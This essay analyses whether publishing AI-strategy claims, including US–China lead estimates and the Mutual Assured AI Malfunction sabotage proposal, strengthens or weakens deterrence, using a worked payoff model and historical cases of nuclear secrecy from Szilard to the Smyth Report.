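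Rendall and colleagues think disbelief in superintelligence leads states to neglect the danger of uncontrolled AI, but also makes preventive war less likely. A paper that convinces governments that superintelligence is real would therefore reduce that neglect but make preventive war more likely. Whether that would be better overall depends on which danger is greater, and on whether the AI systems themselves would soon convince governments anyway. By late 2026 it seemed quite likely that they would, which makes any single paper matter less.

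Belief in a decisive advantage can also overwhelm the argument against racing. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare the situation with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were to fall behind a rival. Someone in that frame of mind would find a risk of war bearable too. (Critics have accused these three authors of a self-fulfilling prophecy of their own, over their proposal for deterrence by sabotage.)

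An author who opposes racing can avoid much of this by questioning whether AI would give the winner a decisive advantage. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* denies that the race has a finish line. It argues that AGI would be a changing set of technologies that competitors could copy, and notes that America's nuclear monopoly lasted just four years. James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. Amodei once wrote that China might take a commanding lead in everything if its AI merely equalled America's. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* replies that China is slow to put new technology to use, and that its cloud computing adoption rate is half America's.

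Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use both approaches in one paper. They first grant that AGI gives a decisive advantage, to show that racing would still be unwise, and then argue that AGI may not give one. This is good philosophy, though an impatient official may stop reading after the first part. An author who thinks the premise is false would do better to start with the doubts, but one who believes it can't honestly do that, and has to decide whether the case against racing will reach as many readers as the premise does.

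### What Amodei tells a rival about the lead

Amodei's 2026 essays call for caution, but Bauschard reports that Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow down more, Chinese projects could pull ahead and would be able to "militarily dominate democracies". The size of the American lead therefore matters a great deal to Amodei's argument, but the passage Bauschard quotes contains no figure for it. Bauschard complains that Amodei leaves unclear which capabilities count, how far ahead anyone is, and for how long.

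Other published estimates of the American lead over China are easy to find. In November 2026, Dan Wang wrote in the Hoover Institution's *America and China* that American laboratories lead by six to nine months and that the United States has about seven times as much computing capacity. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the research lead at a few months and the ratio of computing power at about nine to one. The Asia Society estimates that the gap between the best models is two to three months, down from 12 to 14.

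Amodei believes that "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well. The estimated lead of six to nine months is three to 18 months short of that, and the estimated lead of two to three months is nine to 22 months short. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, argues in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years. He thinks the American lead is much shorter than that, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate.

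Parrack is less worried because he measures the lead in computing power. A leading American laboratory has roughly 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, and he estimates that this could make its research about 1.9 times as fast once the two have equally capable models. If he is right, the United States could use its lead of a few months to work on safety and still keep up. But he warns that the lead would be "functionally illusory" if China could steal the models or copy the methods behind them.

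A Chinese official who read all of this would learn that the gap is small enough to close, that American writers think computing power matters more than current models, and that theft might be the quickest way to catch up. None of this would surprise the official much. Chinese developers know what their own systems can do and can compare them with American models on the market. They know much less about models that American companies have not released. A precise figure from Amodei would therefore be more hazardous than the same figure from Wang or Parrack, because Amodei knows about Anthropic's unreleased models.

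Amodei has been more specific about chips. In his January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that China was "several years behind" in producing frontier chips in quantity, and that the critical period for building powerful AI would very likely fall within those years (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). Beijing surely knows more than Amodei about China's chip factories, so it learns little from the estimate itself. It does learn that an influential American sees the advantage as temporary and expects the decisive years to fall within it.

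Anthropic has made this point to the government directly. Testifying to the Senate for the company, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic's paper on what AI competition might look like in 2028 described a limited window to "lock in" the democracies' lead. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that the company was again urging tighter export controls in July 2026. Researchers might learn more about the influence of strategic claims on American policy from such testimony and lobbying than from the essays, because the speaker, the official audience and the policy requested are all on record.

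The most informative part of Amodei's September essay for China is probably his condition for slowing down. 观察者网 reported that Amodei thinks the United States can slow down only to an extent that leaves China no room to catch up. A Chinese official who reads that has little reason to see the proposal as an offer of mutual restraint, since the United States would slow down only while China stayed behind. The condition may also have been the only way to make slowing down acceptable in Washington, and Amodei does want the United States to seek coordination with China. But Leicht and Singer expect that if Beijing's position changes, it will be when Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models, and an American essay can't provide that evidence.

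## Does publishing sabotage options strengthen deterrence or weaken it?

A government that fears losing the AI race can try to go faster or threaten to sabotage its rival's project. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposal for the second approach. Unlike most strategy writing, it has to be known to the rival to work, because a threat cannot deter a government that is unaware of it. But publishing the proposal also gives the rival a chance to prepare for sabotage.

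### The threat as published

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang published the idea of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) in March 2025. They argue that a state about to build superintelligence could dominate every other state if it keeps control of the system, and would put everyone in danger if it loses control. Other states therefore have a reason to stop the project either way, and they think those states already have the means. They describe MAIM as the default situation among AI powers, whether or not anyone has agreed to it.

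The options escalate from espionage through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres, which the authors think states probably won't need. Above those are wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI.

*Superintelligence Strategy* calls MAIM the default but says that it will need help to stay stable. It recommends that governments tell one another how the escalation ladder works and which AI projects would make them climb it, mainly an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs carry out AI research without human involvement. It also recommends making each side's readiness to attack common knowledge, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a general war, and building data centres far from cities. It cites the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 as a precedent for leaving AI projects open to attack. In that treaty, the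 United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other.

The Center for AI Safety, a research group that Hendrycks directs, summarised the paper in its *AI Safety Newsletter #49* and suggested that the threat of intervention alone might be enough. In the best case, then, governments would read about sabotage without any of them carrying it out.

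### Capabilities that stop working once known

Political scientists know this problem from military secrets. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy all life on earth after an American nuclear attack, but has kept it secret, so it cannot deter an attack. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) points out that announcing the machine would not have made it less effective. Many real capabilities do become less effective once revealed. In the 1960s the United States secretly became very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines. After a spy ring revealed this, the Soviets adopted countermeasures, and the United States needed years to recover even part of the capability it had lost.

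If a government keeps such a capability secret, it deters nobody. If it announces the capability without proof, its rival may think it is bluffing. If it proves that the capability exists, it risks losing it. Green and Long suggest that officials ask whether they have other ways of doing the same thing, and how easily the adversary could respond.

Drawing on Cold War cases, Green and Long (2019) argue in *Conceal or Reveal* that in long peacetime competitions, states are more likely to reveal a capability that they could duplicate and that the adversary may be unable to counter. East German intelligence believed that in the early 1980s the United States had found a way to interfere with Soviet military command systems. The Americans never hinted at it, because they had no substitute and the Soviets could have fixed the weakness fairly cheaply. But in 1983, after the Soviets shot down a Korean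 airliner, the Reagan administration published intercepted conversations of Soviet air defence forces to show that Moscow was lying. It had other sources of intelligence, and changing the whole Soviet communications system would have been slow and expensive.

Their two questions have different answers for different rungs of the MAIM ladder. Everyone knows that the great powers have missiles, and moving a data centre underground would take years, so a state reveals little that the target could use by saying it might strike one. The same is true of pressure on chip supplies. But covert sabotage and cyberattacks may depend on a weakness the target could repair quickly if it knew about it. The threats a state can safely publish are therefore mostly the ones most dangerous to carry out, and it has to be vague about the milder ones it would rather use first.

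A government can sometimes reveal a capability while hiding how it works. The United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft worked, and apparently fed them false information about the technology. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth. *Article Review 145* (Holmes 2020), an assessment of Green and Long's work, recommends the same approach more generally. It adds that forces who never practise with a secret weapon may use it badly.

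All of this advice is for governments revealing their own capabilities. An independent analyst is in a weaker position. Holmes quotes Henry Kissinger's definition of deterrence as the product of capability, will and the opponent's belief in both, so there is no deterrence if any of the three is zero. An analyst who describes a weak point in Country B's AI programme may convince B that Country A has the capability to exploit it. But her analysis also shows B what to repair, and it adds little to B's belief in A's will because she can't commit A's government to using that capability.

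### A worked case

Suppose a state gains 1 if its AI project succeeds, loses 2 if a rival sabotages it, and gets 0 if it gives up the project. If the state puts the chance of sabotage at p, the expected value of going ahead is (1 − p) − 2p, or 1 − 3p, so the state goes ahead when p is below one third.

| What the rival discloses | Chance of sabotage, as the state sees it | True chance | What happens |
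|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 | 0.6 | The state goes ahead, and the two probably clash |
| That it can and will stop such projects | 0.5 | 0.5 | The state gives up |
| How it would do so | 0.25 | 0.25 | The state protects itself and goes ahead |

In the first row, the state expects to gain 0.4, but its project is really worth −0.8, so it enters a clash that it would have avoided had it known more. Rendall and colleagues describe a similar danger, in which a state enters a confrontation without knowing that covert cyberattacks have already compromised its systems, and both sides go to war expecting to win.

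In the second row, the state takes some general precautions, which lower the true chance from 0.6 to 0.5, but it doesn't know what to protect. Going ahead would now be worth -0.5 on average, so it stops. In the third row, it knows exactly what to protect, and going ahead is worth 0.25.

Detailed disclosure leads to a clash 25 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent under secrecy, but the project succeeds 75 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent under secrecy. A rival would therefore prefer detailed disclosure if it mainly wants to avoid fighting, and secrecy if it mainly wants to stop the project.

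The numbers are invented, and changing either of two of them would stop general disclosure from working. One is the loss of 2. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND Corporation critique published the same month as the MAIM paper, that a state that halts its programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival destroys. If L is the extra loss from sabotage compared with halting, the state goes ahead whenever the believed chance of sabotage, p, is below 1/(1 + L). That threshold is one third when L is 2 and two thirds when L is 0.5, so a believed chance of 0.5 stops the state in the first case but not the second. When L is 0, roughly the case Rehman and colleagues describe, the state goes ahead unless sabotage is certain.

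The payoff for giving up may also be lower than 0. If it is −0.6, the state goes ahead whenever p is below about 0.53, so 0.5 is again too low to deter it. A state might expect such a loss because it thinks a rival will build superintelligence first and dominate it. A paper that argues both that the loser of the race will be at the winner's mercy and that anyone who tries to win will be sabotaged gives states a reason to race and a reason to hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that under MAIM the rival cannot win either, but that would reassure only a state that trusts its own ability to sabotage the rival.

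### Is MAIM a forecast or a proposal?

In an appendix of questions and answers, Hendrycks and colleagues deny advocating attacks on AI projects and say they are describing a dynamic rather than recommending it. That is a fair statement of their intentions, but they do recommend measures that would keep sabotage possible, and a reader may act on a description as readily as on advice.

Oliver Habryka, who had curated Andy Jones's post on overhangs, also curated the MAIM paper and praised its "surprising candor and clarity" on subjects that others had left alone. He was especially glad that it openly included conventional strikes on data centres. He least liked that the paper kept presenting things its authors wanted to happen as inevitable while also arguing that they were a good idea, a pattern he had also seen in Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. He thought the paper was trying too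 hard to create a self-fulfilling prophecy.

In April 2025, Wildeford and Delaney also complained, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, that they could not tell whether MAIM was a claim about how the world will work or about how it should. A defender of the MAIM paper conceded in the comments that it could have been clearer. The descriptive claim, he wrote, is that states can cripple a rival's AI project and have reasons to do so if it gets far enough ahead. The normative claim is that they should keep their projects vulnerable even as technology makes it easier to protect them.

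Deterrence is unavoidably self-fulfilling to some degree because, like the bank run in Merton's example, it happens only if people believe in it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that the main governments must already believe in MAIM for it to work, and that someone may always fail to hear about it, which is an argument for publishing. But Habryka's complaint still matters, because an official who thinks mutual sabotage is inevitable has no reason to ask whether a promise not to attack would be safer.

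The evidence that MAIM is already the default is weak. A reader of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, citing the journalist Robert Wright, asked why nobody seemed to be sabotaging American AI projects, given that a rational adversary should have started already. Successful covert sabotage might never become public, so the absence of reports doesn't settle the question. But Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND essay from early 2026, reports that neither the US nor the Chinese government seems to be thinking in these terms. He writes that, by most accounts, Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model, and don't expect a sudden defeat. If so, the paper that proposed MAIM may have described a fear that the officials reading it did not yet have.

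Hendrycks and Khoja, who answered the critics in September 2025, think the officials who matter already knew about these options, because spying on rival AI projects and preparing to disrupt them is part of the job of intelligence agencies and cyber commands, and Chinese analysts are presumably as alert to AI's importance as American ones. The most shocking option was certainly public already, since Eliezer Yudkowsky had written in *Time* in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Many people in AI policy thought this was a terrible blunder, but a commenter who worked in Washington said that people there would consider it a blunder to call something a major threat to national security and then rule out force. For that audience, the MAIM paper was less an idea hazard than an attention hazard. Its new contribution was to arrange known options into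 an escalation ladder and argue that using them could be legitimate.

That second part may have the larger effect. Wildeford and Delaney note that most people consider training an AI normal and firing missiles at data centres unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as officials grasp what superintelligence would mean, and they welcome more acceptance of sabotage in self-defence. But a state that wanted to cripple a competitor's ordinary AI industry could use the same justification, and outsiders would find it hard to tell its sabotage from self-defence.

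### Would the target dig in?

Several early readers thought the paper would defeat its own purpose. One wrote that any country that understood the ladder and still wanted superintelligence first would put its computers deep underground and cut them off from outside networks. Its rivals could then no longer tell whether the people in the bunker were copying an old chatbot or making discoveries that no human could match. The paper recommends that companies protect their AI against terrorists but does not insist on protection against superpowers. Another reader expected work on the first to lead to the second.

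Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain why this could be dangerous. A well-funded project might use AI to find and fix its own security flaws, and better surveillance could make covert sabotage harder. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working, only the threat of missiles would remain. They imagine a state that wrongly believes its rival is training a very advanced system in a particular data centre, perhaps because the rival has begun to hide its work. To keep its threat credible, the state considers firing on the building, at the risk of nuclear war.

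Publishing the escalation ladder could therefore lead states to protect themselves against its lower rungs, leaving their rivals with only the more severe options. How likely this is depends on how difficult and expensive protection is. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that it is very difficult and expensive, because the largest data centres hold billions of dollars' worth of hardware and give off so much heat that companies can't easily put them underground. Protecting everything would also take a long time and slow down the research. They add that a state that fortifies its facilities while refusing to negotiate reveals its intentions to its rivals, and so justifies stronger measures against it.

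In the worked case, the state's project was worth 0.25 after detailed disclosure, a quarter of the value of success. The first argument, from cost, therefore requires protection to cost more than 0.25, so that the state gives up. If success means dominating the world, a quarter of its value would pay for many bunkers. The argument is stronger if protection also takes so long that a rival gets ahead.

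A rival may also benefit if the state spends heavily on protection and goes ahead anyway, because the state then has less money for chips. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure*, written for a Washington defence think tank, describes revealing part of a capability to make competitors spend money on countermeasures to something they don't fully understand. But this works as well for a false threat as for a true one, and an analyst who wrote to induce such spending would be taking part in a deception.

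AI companies would take some protective measures even without any paper on sabotage, because they have to guard their models against thieves. Parrack's warning that theft would make the American lead illusory is reason enough to spend more on this. It would therefore be hard to attribute a well-guarded data centre to the MAIM paper. An underground data centre would be better evidence of the paper's influence, since building underground protects mainly against missiles rather than theft.

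Even if the threat of sabotage works at first, it may not work for long. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that sabotage cannot stop people from finding better algorithms or making better chips. As algorithms and chips improve and developers learn to spread training over many sites, a project will no longer need the huge data centres that make it easy to find. MAIM would then slow the race for a time without ending it. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is a stopgap and hope it will last until states can verify an agreement.

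### Who would believe the threat?

The sharpest criticism of MAIM is that no sensible government would carry it out. Mazarr repeats an argument from the RAND critique, which he co-wrote, that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that the target can make threats too. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. Chinese leaders considering whether to disable an American AI project would have to take that into account, and might rather risk American domination than nuclear war.

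Wildeford and Delaney also list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work: an attack is unmistakable, the victim can see it coming, the victim knows who launched it, the victim's own weapons survive, its retaliation gets through, nuclear weapons do not escape their owners' control, and both sides understand all this. Wildeford and Delaney find that AI sabotage fails or may fail each condition. A publication can help most with the last, by making sure both sides understand the arrangement, and perhaps with the first, by proposing where to draw the line, but it can't make an attack more likely to succeed.

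Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these are the wrong conditions. Nuclear deterrence works by threatening revenge after an attack, whereas MAIM works by threatening to stop a project before it finishes. That doesn't require anyone to survive a first strike. The victim also doesn't need to know who was responsible, because a developer who expects sabotage has a reason to hold back whoever the saboteur might be. This answers the points about surviving and identifying an attack, but not the point about nuclear retaliation, since a government that carries out sabotage can't count on remaining anonymous.

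These criticisms are commitment hazards for any government that wants to rely on the threat. Suppose an attack succeeds 60 per cent of the time once a government has ordered it. If the target thinks its rival is 80 per cent likely to give the order, it puts the chance of successful sabotage at 48 per cent and gives up its project. An analyst then reports, correctly and without revealing anything about any weapon, that the rival's leaders would probably lose their nerve. The target now thinks the order is only 50 per cent likely, which lowers the chance of successful sabotage to 30 per cent, and it goes ahead with the project.

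The critics had a reason to publish despite that logic, because their articles also had readers in the government that would be making the threat. If officials in A overrate their ability to stop B, they may neglect other ways to protect themselves. When B defies the threat, they will have to choose between backing down and escalating further than they intended. When Wildeford and Delaney wrote, no government was openly acting on MAIM's principles, so there was no existing threat for their criticism to weaken, and officials could still use it to decide against making one. The same article would be riskier during a crisis in which one side had just issued an ultimatum.

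Wildeford and Delaney described how the United States could reject MAIM. It could commit in advance to massive retaliation for sabotage, protect its AI projects, and make their progress hard for an enemy to see. They called this risky, but not obviously riskier than a version of MAIM without agreed limits. Readers in Beijing could take that passage as evidence that some American analysts want to keep open the option of winning outright.

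### Drawing the line in public

Deterrence works only if a rival knows which projects would provoke an attack. That line is easy to see with nuclear weapons, since states may own them but must not launch them. But AI improves in small steps, none of which has to look like an attack. Wildeford and Delaney call this the "salami slicing problem".

Hendrycks and Khoja propose the intelligence recursion as a red line. David Abecassis, another critic, objects that a recursion might finish in days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years, and that states could agree on earlier red lines with wider margins. They also deny that deterrence needs exact lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and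 no rival has tested the threshold. Laws also work with inexact terms like "reasonable". If all else fails, they write, a state can use an early and limited act of sabotage to show the target that it has gone too far.

The March paper stressed clarity, so the September reply changes the emphasis without quite contradicting it. A state can be clear about what it fears and how it might respond while leaving the exact trigger vague. This also fits the worked case, in which the state gave up after a general warning and went ahead after a detailed one. The last part of the reply is the least convincing, because if a state first makes its line unambiguous by attacking, the target has to interpret the attack during a crisis.

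Vagueness is also more dangerous when neither side can see clearly what the other is doing. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service and wrongly conclude that it is racing for superintelligence. Sabotage would follow, and then retaliation. Analysts could also miss a real breakthrough because it came from a better algorithm rather than more chips. Arnold points to the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025.

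False alarms weaken deterrence as well as causing attacks. Suppose a state that gives up its project still faces a 30 per cent chance that its rival will attack by mistake. If an attack means a loss of 2, the state's expected loss from giving up is 0.6. The worked case showed that giving up no longer makes sense at that level when the chance of sabotage is 0.5. A threat has to come with a believable promise not to attack a state that complies, and poor intelligence makes that promise hard to believe.

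Publishing the threat may make intelligence even worse. Arnold expects a state that fears sabotage to hide its progress, or to spread false reports that it is further behind than it is. He thinks this would be rational for China, even though it would undermine the arrangement if the United States found out. Two states might even each plan to attack first because each thinks the other is about to. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they argue that this comes from racing to superintelligence and not from MAIM, which at least gives states a motive to accept inspections. They are right that the danger would exist without their paper, but the incentive to hide progress grows with the threat of sabotage, which the paper was meant to publicize.

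Governments usually keep what they say in public separate from what they plan. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, proposes doing this for an American policy to deter theft and sabotage of the country's AI. Officials would work from a detailed, mostly classified framework for responding to each kind of attack. The public would see a short statement, deliberately less specific and written to influence adversaries. This corresponds to the second row of the worked case. However, the agenda aims to deter sabotage, while MAIM needs states to remain free to commit it. If Washington made such a statement and Beijing believed it, Beijing's threat to sabotage American AI, which is one half of MAIM's mutual threat, would become weaker.

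### Two published meanings for a bunker

RAND researchers developed an alternative to MAIM in 2026. Mazarr still thinks MAIM would create what he and his colleagues had called "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment would give one country control of the rest. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, rather than threaten to do so. He also wants the United States to hide, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure so that nobody could gain by striking first. In his view, MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to disarm the other with a first strike, because it would make striking first the rule.

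*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly proposes an AI industry that can ride out an attack, together with defences against new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims neither to win the race nor to slow it down.

Mazarr thus disagrees with Hendrycks and Khoja about what protecting a data centre signals. Suppose the United States moves a large one underground. A reader of Mazarr will think the country is making itself a less tempting target, which should reassure everyone. A reader of Hendrycks and Khoja will think it is escaping the threat that restrains it, and perhaps starting a bid for dominance. If officials in Washington have read Mazarr and officials in Beijing have read Hendrycks and Khoja, each side will alarm the other by doing what it considers sensible.

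The two approaches are also hard to combine. A promise not to attack is hard to believe from a state that keeps insisting on its right to sabotage, and MAIM is a weaker deterrent if both sides build strong defences. Mazarr partly admits a weakness in his own approach. If leaders come to believe that one breakthrough will decide everything, they may attack even if progress is actually gradual. Strong defences would then deter them only if they knew about those defences, so a state following Mazarr's approach must also choose what to reveal. That choice is easier than under MAIM, because a state can usually announce that it has spare data centres without saying where they are.

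An author who writes about sabotage can do useful work without giving details about the means. She can analyze how each government would interpret the other's precautions and publish the analysis where both can read it. If two governments are about to misread each other, privately warning one would leave the other's misreading uncorrected.

She is less able to judge particular weak points. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a 2025 agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), publicly lists sabotage among the subjects that researchers should study. MIRI wants an international halt to superintelligence development. The agenda acknowledges that much of the relevant information is probably classified. That includes the answers to both of Green and Long's questions, so an outsider can't know whether a government has other ways to reach the same target or how quickly the target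 could respond. She may find a weakness in public records that the other side repaired long ago.

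## What did silence and disclosure do in the nuclear arms race?

It is too early to know whether a published analysis of AI sabotage has changed any rival's plans. Historians can better judge the effects of silence and disclosure in the nuclear arms race, because they can read captured German reports, Soviet archives and declassified American estimates. In each of four episodes, people deliberately withheld or released information, but other causes also contributed to the outcome.

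### The fission pact that failed

In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard realised that a nucleus that gave off two neutrons when struck by one might sustain a chain reaction and release enormous energy. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he suggested that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, Britain's leading physicists found secrecy alien and suspected that Szilard wanted to make money from his patent.

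German chemists discovered in December 1938 that neutrons can split uranium, and published almost at once. A chain reaction would be possible only if each fission released enough new neutrons. On 2 February 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris that physicists might have to keep results on this question private. He promised to send a cable if his colleagues agreed to do so. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, wrote to Joliot-Curie about his own fission research without mentioning secrecy. No cable arrived, and in March the Paris team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

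The number of neutrons released per fission was still unpublished, so Szilard kept trying to keep it secret. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to delay Columbia's papers. A group in Washington promised to hold back future results, and two prominent British physicists supported the plan. Under the plan, physicists would send papers to journals to establish who had made a discovery first, the journals would delay printing them, and laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts.

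Joliot-Curie refused to join the secrecy pact. He and his colleagues thought nuclear power was much closer than a bomb. They did not expect everyone to keep an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. They feared losing credit and funding to whoever broke it, and they doubted that anyone could keep privately circulated papers from reaching Germany. A news release had also wrongly reported that the Washington group had already made the same discovery, so the secret seemed to be out. On 22 April, Joliot-Curie's group published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission.

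German physicists wrote to their government about the possibilities, and by the end of the month the war office had a secret project. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. The French paper was therefore an idea hazard. It also included a crucial number, which was too high. The true figure is about 2.5, so the paper made a chain reaction look easier than it was, whereas Columbia's unpublished estimate of about two made it look barely possible.

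MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises a study of Szilard by Katja Grace, says the French paper started nuclear weapons programmes in several countries. The best rival explanation is that the discovery of fission would have started them anyway. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, notes that after hearing of fission, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all thought of a chain reaction within about a week of one another. But measuring the neutrons released by fission was harder, and according to Weart only Paris and Columbia were doing the experiment. If both had kept quiet, Germany might have started its programme some months later, but it is much less likely that it would never have started one.

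### What Germany lacked

In 1940, American physicists agreed to withhold papers on fission, without government involvement. Szilard held back his own paper on reactors in February. He then persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper pointing out that reactors could turn ordinary uranium into a new element, later called plutonium, that would probably also undergo fission. In June, two Berkeley physicists published the first step of that process without seeing its importance, and other scientists protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then arranged for journal editors to send fission papers to a committee. The committee released the harmless ones and circulated the others to a small number of researchers. Breit expected to publish those later with their original dates.

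The most disputed of the withheld results was a measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few, so graphite might work. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep this secret, but complied when George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, made the same request. In January 1941 Walther Bothe measured German graphite and concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons. Germany gave up on graphite and relied on heavy water, which it never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

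Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) offer a strong rival explanation in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*. They argue that Germany had no graphite pure enough to use. A German theorist had calculated that a moderator's neutron absorption could be at most 7.8 millibarns. Bothe measured 9.2 for the best German graphite and, after subtracting the effect of the impurities he could detect, estimated about 7.5 for carbon itself. Fermi's unpublished figure for carbon was 3.0. A German who read it would have suspected that the problem was impurities in the graphite, not the carbon itself.

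But German scientists found this out without Fermi. Within months Wilhelm Hanle detected boron, a strong neutron absorber, in the same graphite. In its February 1942 report on the uranium project, the German army mentioned the boron and judged that purer carbon was practically impossible to make. American petroleum coke, the raw material for the purest graphite, had stopped arriving in Germany in January 1940, and the steel industry was short of all kinds of coke. The United States nearly gave up on graphite too, before physicists learned of an exceptionally clean coke from Pennsylvania. Park and colleagues also think that Fermi's 3.0, which is close to the modern value, was a lucky result of experimental errors. A repeat measurement in 1942 gave 4.9.

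If Fermi had published his carbon results in spring 1940, Germany would have had nearly two more years to look for purer carbon before the army's decision. But it would still have needed to find a new source of coke or invent a way to remove boron, so silence about carbon probably delayed Germany very little.

Withholding Turner's paper had a short-lived effect on Germany as well. According to Ord, the Germans worked out the idea of a plutonium bomb in July 1940, two months after the Americans. The Soviet Union learned of it only in 1943, through spies.

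Some open publications had no more effect than secrecy would have had. Ord reports that Soviet physicists correctly assessed graphite in an American journal in 1940, but none of the countries that needed the result seem to have noticed. By contrast, Rudolf Peierls's general method for calculating how much uranium a bomb would need, which he had hesitated to publish, did find readers. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview*, the historian David Holloway explains that two Soviet physicists used Peierls's paper to work out that about 10 kilograms would be enough. The German invasion interrupted their work before they could publish or build on it.

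MIRI concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but may not have mattered much because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons. This seems right. In 1939 Szilard could not have known that Germany would run short of coke or that its army would lose interest, so his caution was reasonable even if it made little difference.

### Flyorov notices the missing papers

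The later silence also had a drawback. Georgy Flyorov (also spelled Flerov) was a Soviet physicist who had helped discover in 1940 that uranium can split without being struck by a neutron. In 1942, while serving in the air force, he noticed that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics. He correctly concluded that the United States had a secret project, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging him to restart Soviet research.

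Breit's committee had prevented an enemy hazard but created an attention hazard. Flyorov learned nothing about how to build a bomb from the missing papers, but their absence suggested that the Americans thought the idea worth hiding. Bostrom saw this danger in clumsy suppression, although the physicists had not been especially clumsy. They still allowed harmless papers through, but anyone who followed the field could see that its best-known authors had stopped publishing. Ord doubts that the United States could realistically have prevented this. He also dates the Soviet discovery to 1940, two years before Flyorov's letter.

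It is unclear whether the letter made any difference. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* profile says that Stalin may never have seen it. The best rival explanation for the Soviet decision is espionage. In October 1941 a Soviet agent in London passed on the MAUD Report, in which British scientists concluded that a bomb could be built within a few years. Moscow did nothing at first, partly because German troops were approaching the city and partly because Lavrentiy Beria, head of the secret police, suspected a trick. Further intelligence about German research then arrived, and in September 1942 Stalin signed an order to investigate a uranium bomb.

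Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina (2025), in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*, credit both the advice of scientists and the work of spies. A 1995 review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books leaves open whether Flyorov's letter alone would have been enough. Doubt seems justified, since even the MAUD Report had failed to persuade Moscow a few months earlier. But anyone with a library could check Flyorov's evidence, which was an advantage over a stolen document. This might have mattered to a man as suspicious as Beria, if the argument ever reached him.

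Whatever caused the 1942 order, the project stayed small. Holloway estimates that it employed about 1,000 people or fewer in early 1945. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin turned it into a crash programme, and by 1951 it involved more than 600,000 people. Ord argues that one of the most important secrets was that a bomb was feasible, because governments had been reluctant to spend so much on something that might fail. Physicists could no longer keep the bomb's feasibility secret once the United States had used it.

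### The Smyth Report

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government released a general account of how it had built the bomb. The Smyth Report, by project physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth, described how to separate uranium isotopes, build reactors and make plutonium. It did not mention implosion, the Nagasaki bomb's method of compressing plutonium with explosives.

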